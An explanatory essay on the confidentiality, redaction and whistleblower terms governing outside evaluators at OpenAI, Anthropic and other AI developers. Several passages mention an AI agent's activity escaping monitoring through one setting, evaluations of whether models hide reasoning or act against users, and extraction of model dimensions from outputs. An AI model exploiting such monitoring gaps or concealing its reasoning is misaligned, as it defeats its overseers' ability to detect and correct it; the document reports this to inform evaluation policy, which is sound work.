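A secrecy duty forbids an evaluator from publishing criticism that reveals confidential information, but not the same criticism drawn from the company's public reports. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even when every fact behind it is public. OpenAI used to put such clauses in its agreements with departing staff, but the tester contracts it excerpted contain none.

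Publication review is a developer's contractual right to see, redact or block findings before they appear. In its mildest form, the developer reads a draft and points out mistakes, but the evaluator may ignore its comments. A right to redact lets the developer remove particular passages, ideally on grounds listed in the contract. A right of approval lets it veto publication. This can have the same effect as a non-disparagement clause, even if the contract doesn't mention criticism, because the developer can refuse to approve a report it dislikes.

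### Testing before release

OpenAI's 2025 terms gave it the right to approve publication of outside evaluators' findings, which the company said it used to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published a comparison of developers' testing arrangements, based partly on a survey of the companies. It reported that OpenAI required approval for findings from the pre-release period, but that evaluators who independently tested the released model could publish without it. OpenAI also made the final decision on how to describe outsiders' work in its system cards, the reports it issues with new models, though it first showed evaluators its summaries so they could check the facts.

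Other companies' terms varied. Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish after company review and possible redaction. Google DeepMind didn't name its outside testers, and its own staff wrote up the results. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported the most permissive rule, under which evaluators needed no approval to publish after release. But the only partner it identified was an academy under a Chinese ministry, which may have other reasons not to publish.

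METR's experience is the best evidence of how OpenAI used its veto. METR disclosed in its GPT-5 report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR (2025) went through a similar process for its review of how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model. METR didn't change its conclusions in either case. In the gpt-oss review, it criticized OpenAI for not sharing the thresholds used to classify a model as high-risk or the reasoning behind them, and marked one of its six most urgent recommendations as only partly addressed.

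So OpenAI approved at least some text that it probably didn't want published. But a report that a developer blocks leaves no public trace, particularly when the contract is secret, so approved criticism can't show how often a veto suppresses other material.

Evaluators also have information to protect, because a developer that keeps the questions from a private test can train its next model to pass it. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice agree not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' express permission. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai didn't retain this data, while OpenAI offered the same on request where technically feasible.

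### The agreements of autumn 2026

In embedded evaluation, by contrast, evaluators see more and developers give up some control over the conclusions. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that under Anthropic's October terms, METR publishes its risk assessments and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove specified categories of information, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work, and it encourages staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues on the risk team.

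The amount of a report lost to redaction can vary widely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For that review, METR saw five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR stated that its review contained no specific redactions requested by Anthropic, and it tried to mark the conclusions that rested on nonpublic evidence. By contrast, METR's October report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research lost most of its most informative evidence to redaction.

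In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic to explain the October redactions. White (2026), writing as Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4, repeating the company's concern about helping rivals and declining to give the committee the full report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

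An evaluator can keep control of its conclusions but lose the means to persuade sceptics. The public can still read METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Anthropic broadly agrees with the report's conclusions, but anyone who doubts them has to decide whether to trust METR.

OpenAI's November agreements vary by evaluator. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the text before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". That last phrase could cover almost everything an embedded evaluator learns. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can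 also complain to the committee about access or redactions.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction. Charnock and colleagues argue for embedded assessments largely because developers' internal use of AI creates risks that tests of released products miss. Transluce can examine some of these risks and report them to the board, but it can publish only its results on released models.

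Apollo Research negotiated terms that are better in some respects. It will publish two reports, one on internal deployment. According to the summary of its terms that Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learned from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

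Attestation is sensible because engineers speak loosely, and an offhand remark shouldn't appear in a report as company fact. But Charnock and colleagues value staff interviews because employees know things that nobody has written down, which are the hardest for an outsider to establish any other way. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team routinely ignores its alarms and the logs don't show it, OpenAI decides whether the remark gets into the report. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to attest to something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

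Goodfire's researchers will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's safety staff, and publish findings as the work proceeds. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

### How these terms compare with an employee's

New employees at American technology companies typically sign a confidentiality and invention agreement. They promise to keep the employer's information secret during and after the job, and they assign to the employer the inventions they make in the course of their work. In California, the assignment generally can't cover an invention that an employee develops entirely in their own time, without the employer's equipment or trade secrets, unless it relates to the employer's business or results from their work for the employer. Employees normally need permission to publish research, and the employer can refuse for any ordinary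 business reason.

Bounty participants can face secrecy terms almost as broad in return for far less access. In OpenAI's 2025 bounties on its biological safeguards, accepted participants signed an NDA covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with the company. It makes sense to keep a method for extracting dangerous biological information secret, but the same wording covers a participant's general impression that the safeguards are weak.

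| Contract | Who signs | What they may publish | Who may redact | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical employee agreement, California | the employee | nothing confidential without permission | employer, which can also refuse outright | any ordinary business reason |
| OpenAI pre-release testing, 2025 | the testing organisation; individuals in some cases | findings on unreleased models, with written approval | OpenAI, which can also refuse outright | confidentiality and factual accuracy |
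| OpenAI biological-safeguards bounty, 2025 | each participant | nothing the NDA covers without permission | OpenAI | not stated |
| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | METR; any personal agreements are not public | risk assessments, with no company veto | Anthropic | specified categories of information |
| OpenAI and Transluce, November 2026 | Transluce; any personal agreements are not public | findings on released models only | OpenAI, by request | intellectual property and other non-public information |
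| OpenAI and Apollo Research, November 2026 | Apollo; any personal agreements are not public | two reports; staff remarks only if attested or independently established | OpenAI, by request | confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

The argument for withholding access assumes that the developer's secrecy terms bind outsiders less than employees. The table gives little support for that assumption in the case of pre-release testers and bounty hunters. Embedded evaluators do have more freedom to publish conclusions, but developers chose to allow this because an employee's duty of silence would defeat the purpose of the visit. The developer can still have training details removed. Outsiders may be less bound where only their organisation has signed, but a developer can largely fix that by having each visitor sign a short personal undertaking.

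Cooling-off periods may restrict outside evaluators more than employees. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include them, although California generally forbids employers to impose them on departing staff. State law voids most contracts that stop a person from practising a lawful profession, including some that the person never signed. A California court might therefore refuse to enforce a cooling-off period that prevents an evaluator from taking a job at a rival. It would be more likely to enforce a promise by the evaluator's organisation not to assign the same person to a rival for six months, because California courts judge restraints between businesses by whether they are reasonable.

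### The right to describe the limits

OpenAI agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, a term that Apollo considers essential to its pilot and calls "meta-transparency". Apollo can list the questions it couldn't assess, report that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has a similar right, and says it will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined and what difference that made. It will record these conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems.

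This differs from the 2025 wording, which made the contract's own terms confidential. METR told readers about OpenAI's approval process at the time, but a tester working under that wording would have needed OpenAI's permission to do so. The evaluator now has a right to disclose that process.

Apollo used the right less than three weeks after announcing the pilot, saying publicly on December 4 that OpenAI had narrowed the work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. If Apollo had lacked this right, readers could easily have taken a later report of "no evidence of subversion" as reassurance.

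Meta-transparency doesn't give anyone the missing evidence, though. Readers learn that a redaction mattered but not what it removed, and a company can decide to accept the embarrassment. Evaluators also have reasons to describe restrictions gently. Transluce, for instance, hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 with broader access, which is still under negotiation.

### Review, redaction and the veto

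Developers have good reasons to want to see a draft. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)*, which argues for much more outside scrutiny, accepts that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential. A report can reveal a weakness that attackers could use before the company has fixed it. In September 2026 OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers have long given companies time to fix flaws before publishing them. Google's Project Zero, which hunts for software flaws, normally allows 90 days.

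Drafts also contain mistakes, and review should give researchers a chance to correct them. It worked this way when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. They originally planned two days onsite, but according to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI agreed to two further visits so that the investigators could clear up questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report.

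Developers also worry about lawsuits. Once they share board minutes or incident reports with an outsider, a litigant may be able to obtain them, and a published account of a failure can help someone sue. Company lawyers are cautious for this reason, but it is a poor reason to let them edit the findings. The legal risk comes largely from the failure itself, and confidentiality isn't meant to protect a company from the consequences of its own conduct.

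A developer can remove secrets from a report, fix flaws during a fixed delay before publication and point out errors, all without a veto. A veto also lets it suppress conclusions, which distorts the public record even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators examine ten models and find serious problems in three, and developers block two of those three reports. Readers then see serious problems in one of eight reports, or about 13%, when the true rate was 30%. Even an unused veto can do damage, because evaluators who expect a developer to object may soften their drafts before sending them.

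More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on September 18. The letter has five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, disclose conflicts of interest and keep full editorial control. No payment may depend on what they find.
2. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
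3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Developers should limit the scope of NDAs and allow direct contact with the board.
4. Developers should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that survives a falling-out.
5. Evaluators should have the access of senior employees who do comparable risk work, with exceptions for customers' and other third parties' data.

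The third condition allows redaction only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security and public safety. It doesn't allow redaction to avoid commercial embarrassment. The time limit is hard to accept for training methods, because a good training recipe may be worth hiding for years, whereas a flaw in a monitoring system stops being dangerous once the company repairs it. No developer is likely to agree if "time-limited" means that the recipe must eventually be disclosed, but the condition is reasonable if it only means that the developer has to make its redactions promptly.

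The signatories include people from Transluce, METR and SecureBio, who signed in a personal capacity. All three organizations evaluate frontier developers' models and gain from better terms. The letter and OpenAI's principles are best read as opening positions from opposite sides, though the signatories' interest doesn't make the letter's conditions wrong.

Charnock and colleagues, whose paper comes mainly from the research group GovAI, propose something close to the Forum's third condition. The evaluator would share the report with the developer before publication, and the developer would have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so that the developer couldn't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and would state whether any redaction is material to the conclusions. They also want detailed public reports at least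 every quarter, followed by a response in which the developer explains which recommendations it will adopt. Agreeing on a template in advance would save both sides from negotiating each contract from scratch.

Someone still has to decide whether a disputed passage is sensitive. Under the OpenAI pilots, disagreements go up through company executives to the board's safety committee, which has some independence but is part of the organisation being evaluated. A neutral expert who has signed the same NDA and must rule within a week or so would be fairer to both sides. Without one, a developer with even a narrow right to redact can redact more than it should, because only the developer and the evaluator see the removed text.

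### Three findings

If an embedded evaluator discovers that training on data in a particular order makes a model far better at long tasks, every contract in the table allows the developer to block publication of the finding. The Forum and GovAI would allow this too. The public loses little, since the finding doesn't show whether the model is safe.

Deciding what to publish is harder when the training method itself causes the danger, for example by rewarding a model for hiding its reasoning. Readers need to know about the effect but probably don't need the details of the method. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a workable approach, in which the developer states a safety claim and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify it. One of the claims in Apollo's OpenAI pilot is that training didn't incentivise subversion. If Apollo found that it did, it could publish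 that finding and explain how it knows, but leave out the training details. OpenAI could redact some of the evidence, but under the agreed terms it couldn't redact the finding for being unwelcome.

The contracts also limit what can be published about serious safety failures. During its March pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could relabel an AI agent's activity so that the activity bypassed monitoring entirely. An employee who found this would normally have to keep it inside the company, except for disclosures the law protects. A tester under OpenAI's 2025 terms would need written approval to publish it. Under Anthropic's October terms, METR could publish the conclusion that monitoring had a serious gap, though Anthropic might be able to remove the details. At OpenAI, Transluce couldn't publish a failure that appeared only in an internal model, however serious,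 and would have to rely on the safety committee to act.

For a flaw like this, a good contract would let the evaluator announce immediately that the monitoring had failed and roughly how badly, then publish the technical details after a repair or a fixed deadline, whichever came first. Even the short announcement gives an attacker a hint, but that risk is reasonable because the people relying on the monitoring would otherwise go on trusting it.

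The third finding is an architecture detail, such as the width of a model's internal layers, that a researcher works out from the model's outputs alone. OpenAI's 2025 NDA wording covers this detail even though nobody disclosed it, because the outputs of an unreleased model are confidential and so is the work a tester produces from them. The exception for independent development wouldn't apply, since it covers only people who had no access to the protected information.

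Researchers without special access have made the same kind of inference using only a public interface. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the width of several OpenAI models by analysing the probabilities those models returned. They told OpenAI before publishing and withheld the figure for one model. They had not signed an evaluator's NDA, although OpenAI's ordinary terms of use also restrict reverse engineering.

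Such a number rarely affects a safety conclusion, so a pre-release tester who finds one usually loses little by keeping quiet. If it does, perhaps because the model seems much larger than its developer told a regulator, the tester could wait for the launch and ask a colleague who never had early access to repeat the analysis on the public version. Such a colleague may be hard to find at an organisation with a few dozen staff, most of whom have worked on the same evaluation.

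## Disclosures that secrecy duties cannot forbid

Several laws let people report suspected wrongdoing to the authorities whatever their NDA says. An evaluator who suspects that a developer misled a regulator about a model's size may therefore be able to report it before the model launches. However, legislators wrote these laws mainly for employees, and only some of the wording covers outside evaluators.

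The laws also differ in how they protect people. Some give immunity from lawsuits over the disclosure, some void the contract term that forbids it, and some ban retaliation such as dismissal. A ban on dismissal does little for outside researchers, who have no job at the developer to lose, but a lawsuit could bankrupt them or their employer.

### Reports to officials and lawyers

The broadest American protection is an immunity in federal trade-secret law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b). The text reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual-property agency, protects "an individual" from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects disclosure in a court filing made under seal. Because the immunity applies to "an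 individual", it covers a METR employee or a graduate student as fully as the developer's own staff.

The statute mentions contractors and consultants for a narrower purpose, which is to count individuals in those roles as employees under its notice rule. Employers must mention the immunity in any employee contract that governs confidential information. An employer that omits the notice can't recover exemplary damages or lawyers' fees from the employee.

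It is less clear whether a developer owes this notice to someone else's staff. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes Ryan Greenblatt as a Redwood Research employee who worked on OpenAI's premises under contract to METR. A court might or might not regard him as OpenAI's contractor too, but he would have the immunity either way.

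The immunity doesn't cover telling a journalist or another evaluator. The officials it lists are American, so it doesn't cover a report to the UK's AI Security Institute or the EU's AI Office. It requires a suspected violation of law, which a dangerous model may not involve. It also doesn't excuse unlawful access to the material.

The most awkward gap is that the immunity applies to trade-secret claims, but a developer can also sue for breach of contract. American courts often refuse to enforce a contract that would stop someone reporting a crime, but a researcher can't be sure the judge will. Even a good immunity defence can take time to succeed. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee who had given company documents to his lawyer asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the company's suit. The judge refused because the immunity depended on facts about the employee's purpose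 that the court had not yet examined.

### Reports to the SEC

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbids anyone to impede an individual from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule isn't limited to employers and employees. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million to settle charges over confidentiality agreements it had made with clients. The SEC has also enforced the rule against a privately held company, so being privately held doesn't exempt a developer.

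The rule helps when a developer has misled investors about a safety problem. For example, if a developer tells investors that its monitoring catches nearly all dangerous behaviour, an evaluator who has found that it misses most of that behaviour can report this to the SEC. The evaluator may have nothing to report if the developer has told investors that its monitoring is poor.

### State laws on AI and whistleblowing

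California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids a frontier developer to use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An embedded evaluator does almost exactly this work but isn't the developer's employee. A genuinely independent contractor isn't an employee for this purpose either. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

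SB 53 still helps outsiders indirectly. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. An evaluator whose findings contradict a developer's public claims can therefore suspect a violation of law, as the federal immunity requires. SB 53 also requires the state to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't say that using it overrides an NDA.

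New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, leaves whistleblower protection to the state's general labour law. Section 740 of that law protects people who tell a supervisor or public body about illegal activity or a substantial and specific danger to the public. Since 2022 it has covered independent contractors who are not themselves employers. But it applies to the activities of the person's own employer, so it is much better suited to a freelance tester than to a METR employee reporting on Anthropic. The general Illinois Whistleblower Act also protects reports to government agencies, but excludes genuinely independent contractors.

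### Europe

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers far more people. It protects anyone who learns of a breach of certain EU laws through work, including the self-employed, volunteers, trainees and people who work under the direction of contractors and suppliers. The EU's AI Act extended the directive to breaches of that act from August 2026. A contract can't waive the protection. The directive also covers forms of retaliation that an outsider is likely to face, such as blacklisting and early cancellation of a services contract, and protects organisations connected with the whistleblower. A developer that cut off an evaluation group because one of its staff had made a protected report could therefore be breaking the law.

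The EU whistleblower directive can even protect someone who goes to the press, if official channels have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. But the directive operates through member states' laws, so it offers little protection to an evaluator in San Francisco who reports to a Californian official.

Britain's Employment Rights Act voids contract terms that forbid a protected disclosure, and its definition of a worker includes some people whom one organisation supplies to work for another. An outside evaluator embedded in a developer's London office might qualify as a worker, depending on who set the terms of the work.

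| Law | Protected reports | Developer's employee | Self-employed contractor | Evaluator employed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | suspected illegality, to US officials or a lawyer | yes | yes | yes |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | possible securities violations, to the SEC | yes | yes | yes |
| California SB 53 | catastrophic danger or breach of SB 53, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues | safety-risk staff only | no | no |
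| New York Labor Law, Section 740 | illegality or public danger, to a supervisor or public body | yes | yes, unless also an employer | doubtful |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | illegality or public danger, to a supervisor or government agency | yes | generally no | doubtful |
| EU whistleblower directive | breaches of listed EU laws, internally, to authorities and sometimes in public | yes | yes | yes, where a member state's law applies |
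| UK Employment Rights Act | crimes, legal breaches and dangers, through set channels | yes | some | possibly |

US law protects outsiders well when they report illegal conduct to the right official, but poorly when they report a danger that breaks no law. An employee on the developer's safety team can report both under SB 53.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

A legal right to speak doesn't help much if a company can penalise speaking in other ways. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a release that included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, which they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth.

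Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision allowing it to do so should never have existed, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the non-disparagement clause, except where OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them.

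Dropping the clause left ordinary confidentiality duties in place. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that these duties prevented them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories offered few details. The letter alone doesn't show whether contracts kept them from saying more or they had little to reveal.

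In July the Washington Post reported on a whistleblower complaint to the SEC alleging that OpenAI's agreements had made staff waive their right to whistleblower awards and get consent before giving information to federal regulators. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

A developer can't threaten an evaluator's equity if the evaluator holds none, as Anthropic requires, but it can decline to invite the evaluator back. It can do this without spending money or relying on a contract clause. Among the laws in the table, the EU directive addresses this most directly.

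### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It has not published the specific findings.

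The researchers replied with a four-page letter on October 8 and separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, orally and not in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, and added that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI had told her it fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department hadn't. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it in his work with other companies. All three deny leaking to The Information, a technology news site that had reported concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model.

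Outsiders can't settle who is right, and OpenAI's account and Korbak's may be compatible. If Korbak sent METR something he shouldn't have, OpenAI could call that a breach of its information rules, while Korbak could fairly say that he lost his job over his communication with METR. Wang's account is harder to explain as punishment for contact with outside evaluators, because it concerns internal email. It resembles what Hurel and colleagues call access persistence, in which permissions outlast the need for them, though here the person was an insider.

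Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. That slightly overstates their control, since METR had published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in August. But OpenAI had chosen to give METR access and had kept broad rights over what it could publish.

Company rules usually let staff see information that outsiders may not, but an evaluator invited to examine an incident belongs to neither group. If an employee answers the evaluator's question, managers may later disagree about whether the employee was doing assigned work or disclosing secrets to another organisation. The employee bears most of the risk. METR had an agreement that set out its position, whereas Korbak apparently had only a job description and his own judgement.

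Whistleblower law might not have helped Korbak either. SB 53 doesn't protect reports made to an embedded evaluator, even reports of a catastrophic danger. An employee who talks to evaluators therefore relies on the developer's permission and should get it in writing. A developer could list the subjects that staff may discuss, name someone to rule on doubtful cases, and promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake within the scope of the assessment. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to be open with METR, which is a good start but not a promise of protection.

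In an older case involving a similar dispute, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive. He also said that HR had warned him for sending the board a memo about security (summarised in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*). OpenAI said the security concerns he had raised didn't lead to his dismissal.

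The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing outside audits. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). METR was among the groups it named in November. The work with METR didn't end, but Apollo has since complained of narrowed access. Twenty House Democrats also wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026).

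### Whether strict secrecy suppresses safety findings

Critics of developers' secrecy terms often say that they have a chilling effect, meaning that people keep quiet even about things they could lawfully disclose. Applied to safety findings, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who work inside a developer, or alongside its staff, learn of dangers that nobody else can see.
2. Their secrecy terms cover most of what they learn, including the dangers.
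3. The legal exceptions are narrow and hard to interpret, so a cautious person treats everything as forbidden.
4. No permitted channel takes the finding to someone who is able and willing to act on it.
5. Strict secrecy terms therefore suppress safety findings.

METR discovered that one setting could hide an AI agent's activity from Anthropic's monitors. Few outsiders could have found this, which supports the first premise. OpenAI's 2025 tester contracts support the second premise because they made the testers' own findings confidential.

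The best evidence for the third premise, which is about behaviour, comes from other industries. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied laws in California, Illinois and New Jersey that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. They used anonymous employer reviews on Glassdoor to compare industries that use NDAs heavily with those that don't, before and after the laws. Reviews became more negative where NDAs were common, and reviewers hid less about themselves. Broad NDAs had apparently kept workers from sharing information that other workers would have wanted.

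People also obey contract terms that no court would enforce. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) found that workers who had signed noncompete agreements were less likely to leave for a competitor, even in states that don't enforce such agreements. An evaluator could easily obey an overbroad NDA in the same way.

The evidence from these workers may not apply to AI evaluators, whose situation is quite different. The chilling effect could be stronger among evaluators, because one who discloses a finding may be one of six people who could have known it, whereas a worker who anonymously posts a bad review of a manager risks very little. But evaluators' organisations have lawyers and exist to report problems, which should make the effect weaker. No study has measured it among evaluators.

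The testimony from AI companies comes mostly from former employees. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence, according to Fortune (2024). Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on policy, wrote when he left that the company had increasingly limited what he could publish, Fortune (2024) reported that October. These accounts are credible, but they mostly concern the company refusing permission to publish rather than people staying silent for fear of a lawsuit.

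Secrecy can also stop staff from speaking openly to evaluators. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. If the October dismissals have made OpenAI's staff warier of METR, as the fired researchers fear, evaluators will learn less even if their own contracts are generous.

The argument is weakest in claiming that findings cannot reach anyone able to act on them. Charnock and colleagues note that when METR found a bug that left some of Anthropic's AI agents unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, even though METR's report describes no formal escalation procedure. Anthropic learned of the bug well before the public did.

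Developers can reply that narrow redaction rules and a route to the board make leaks unnecessary. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take a serious finding first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body if the response is inadequate, and in exceptional cases to a government body. They concede that the last step may be hard to agree on while embedded assessments remain voluntary.

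This reply is convincing when the developer wants to fix the problem, but much less so when the fix would delay a profitable model, because the board may share management's reasons for not acting. How much a developer can redact also depends on how the redaction rules are worded. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. METR reported that, apart from the cases it explicitly noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI therefore seems to have used a very broad power with restraint, but one investigation of an incident that was already public is weak evidence of what a developer would do with a damaging secret.

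Strict nondisclosure terms probably keep safety findings from the public, but there is less reason to think they keep those findings from engineers who could fix the problem. The worst case is a serious danger that the developer knows about and has decided to tolerate. American law also protects outsiders least in this case, if the danger breaks no law.

### Safe harbours and a right to report

A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. Security researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software often have one. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking AI companies for the same protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a study of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. Their terms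 of service commonly forbade testing that safety research requires, and researchers who did it anyway risked a ban or a lawsuit.

Under the proposal, developers would stop suing good-faith researchers and suspending their accounts. This would help academics and others who test public models without a contract. It would do less for embedded evaluators, who already have permission to test and mainly need to know what they may report.

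Charnock and colleagues suggest writing a safe harbour into the evaluation agreement. It would cover testing within the agreed scope and reporting through the agreed process, and would lapse if the evaluator went beyond them. Developers should be able to accept this, since it gives evaluators a reason to stay within the rules. But it would not protect an evaluator in the difficult case where the agreed process has failed and they report outside it.

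For that case, Charnock and colleagues say agreements should preserve any applicable whistleblowing rights and include exceptions to confidentiality. The exceptions matter more, because SB 53 gives embedded evaluators no rights to preserve. The contract would have to grant the right itself, for example by letting each evaluator tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about anything that a covered employee could lawfully report. The developer's own safety staff can already make these disclosures, so a developer that refused would find it harder to argue that it fears leaks rather than scrutiny.

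## Trade-secret law for employees and outsiders

Trade-secret law lets a developer sue even people who never signed an NDA or any other contract with it, such as a rival that buys a training method from an evaluator and knows the evaluator had no right to sell it. The main federal statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), which lets a trade secret's owner sue in federal court. Nearly every state, including California, has a similar law.

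### What a developer has to prove

A developer suing under the DTSA has to prove four things:

1. Secrecy: people who could profit from the information don't generally know it and couldn't readily work it out by proper means.
2. Value from secrecy: the information is worth money, or might be, because others don't have it.
3. Reasonable measures: the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret.
4. Misappropriation: the defendant acquired it by improper means, such as theft or bribery, or disclosed or used it in breach of a duty, and knew or should have known this.

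The developer also has to describe the secret in enough detail for the defendant to respond. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that a company can't simply claim that whatever its AI system does is its secret. The burden of proof can decide a case. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned a $40 million verdict because the jury instructions wrongly made the defendant prove that others could have lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered the claimed secrets, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*.

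### Weights, methods, findings and unreleased models

Model weights are the clearest case of a trade secret, because nobody outside the company has them and they would save a rival the cost of training. But they can lose that protection once they spread. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court lifted an order against a man who had posted a decryption program, because the program had probably spread across the internet before he posted it. Similarly, whoever first uploaded Meta's LLaMA weights could still be liable, but Meta would have struggled to stop people from sharing them after they had spread widely.

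A training method qualifies as a trade secret if the developer can separate it from what the field already knows. Many of the ingredients appear in published papers, so the secret often lies in how they are combined, or in knowing which promising ideas failed. Vague claims do badly in court. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tried to block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. A judge refused in March 2026 and criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

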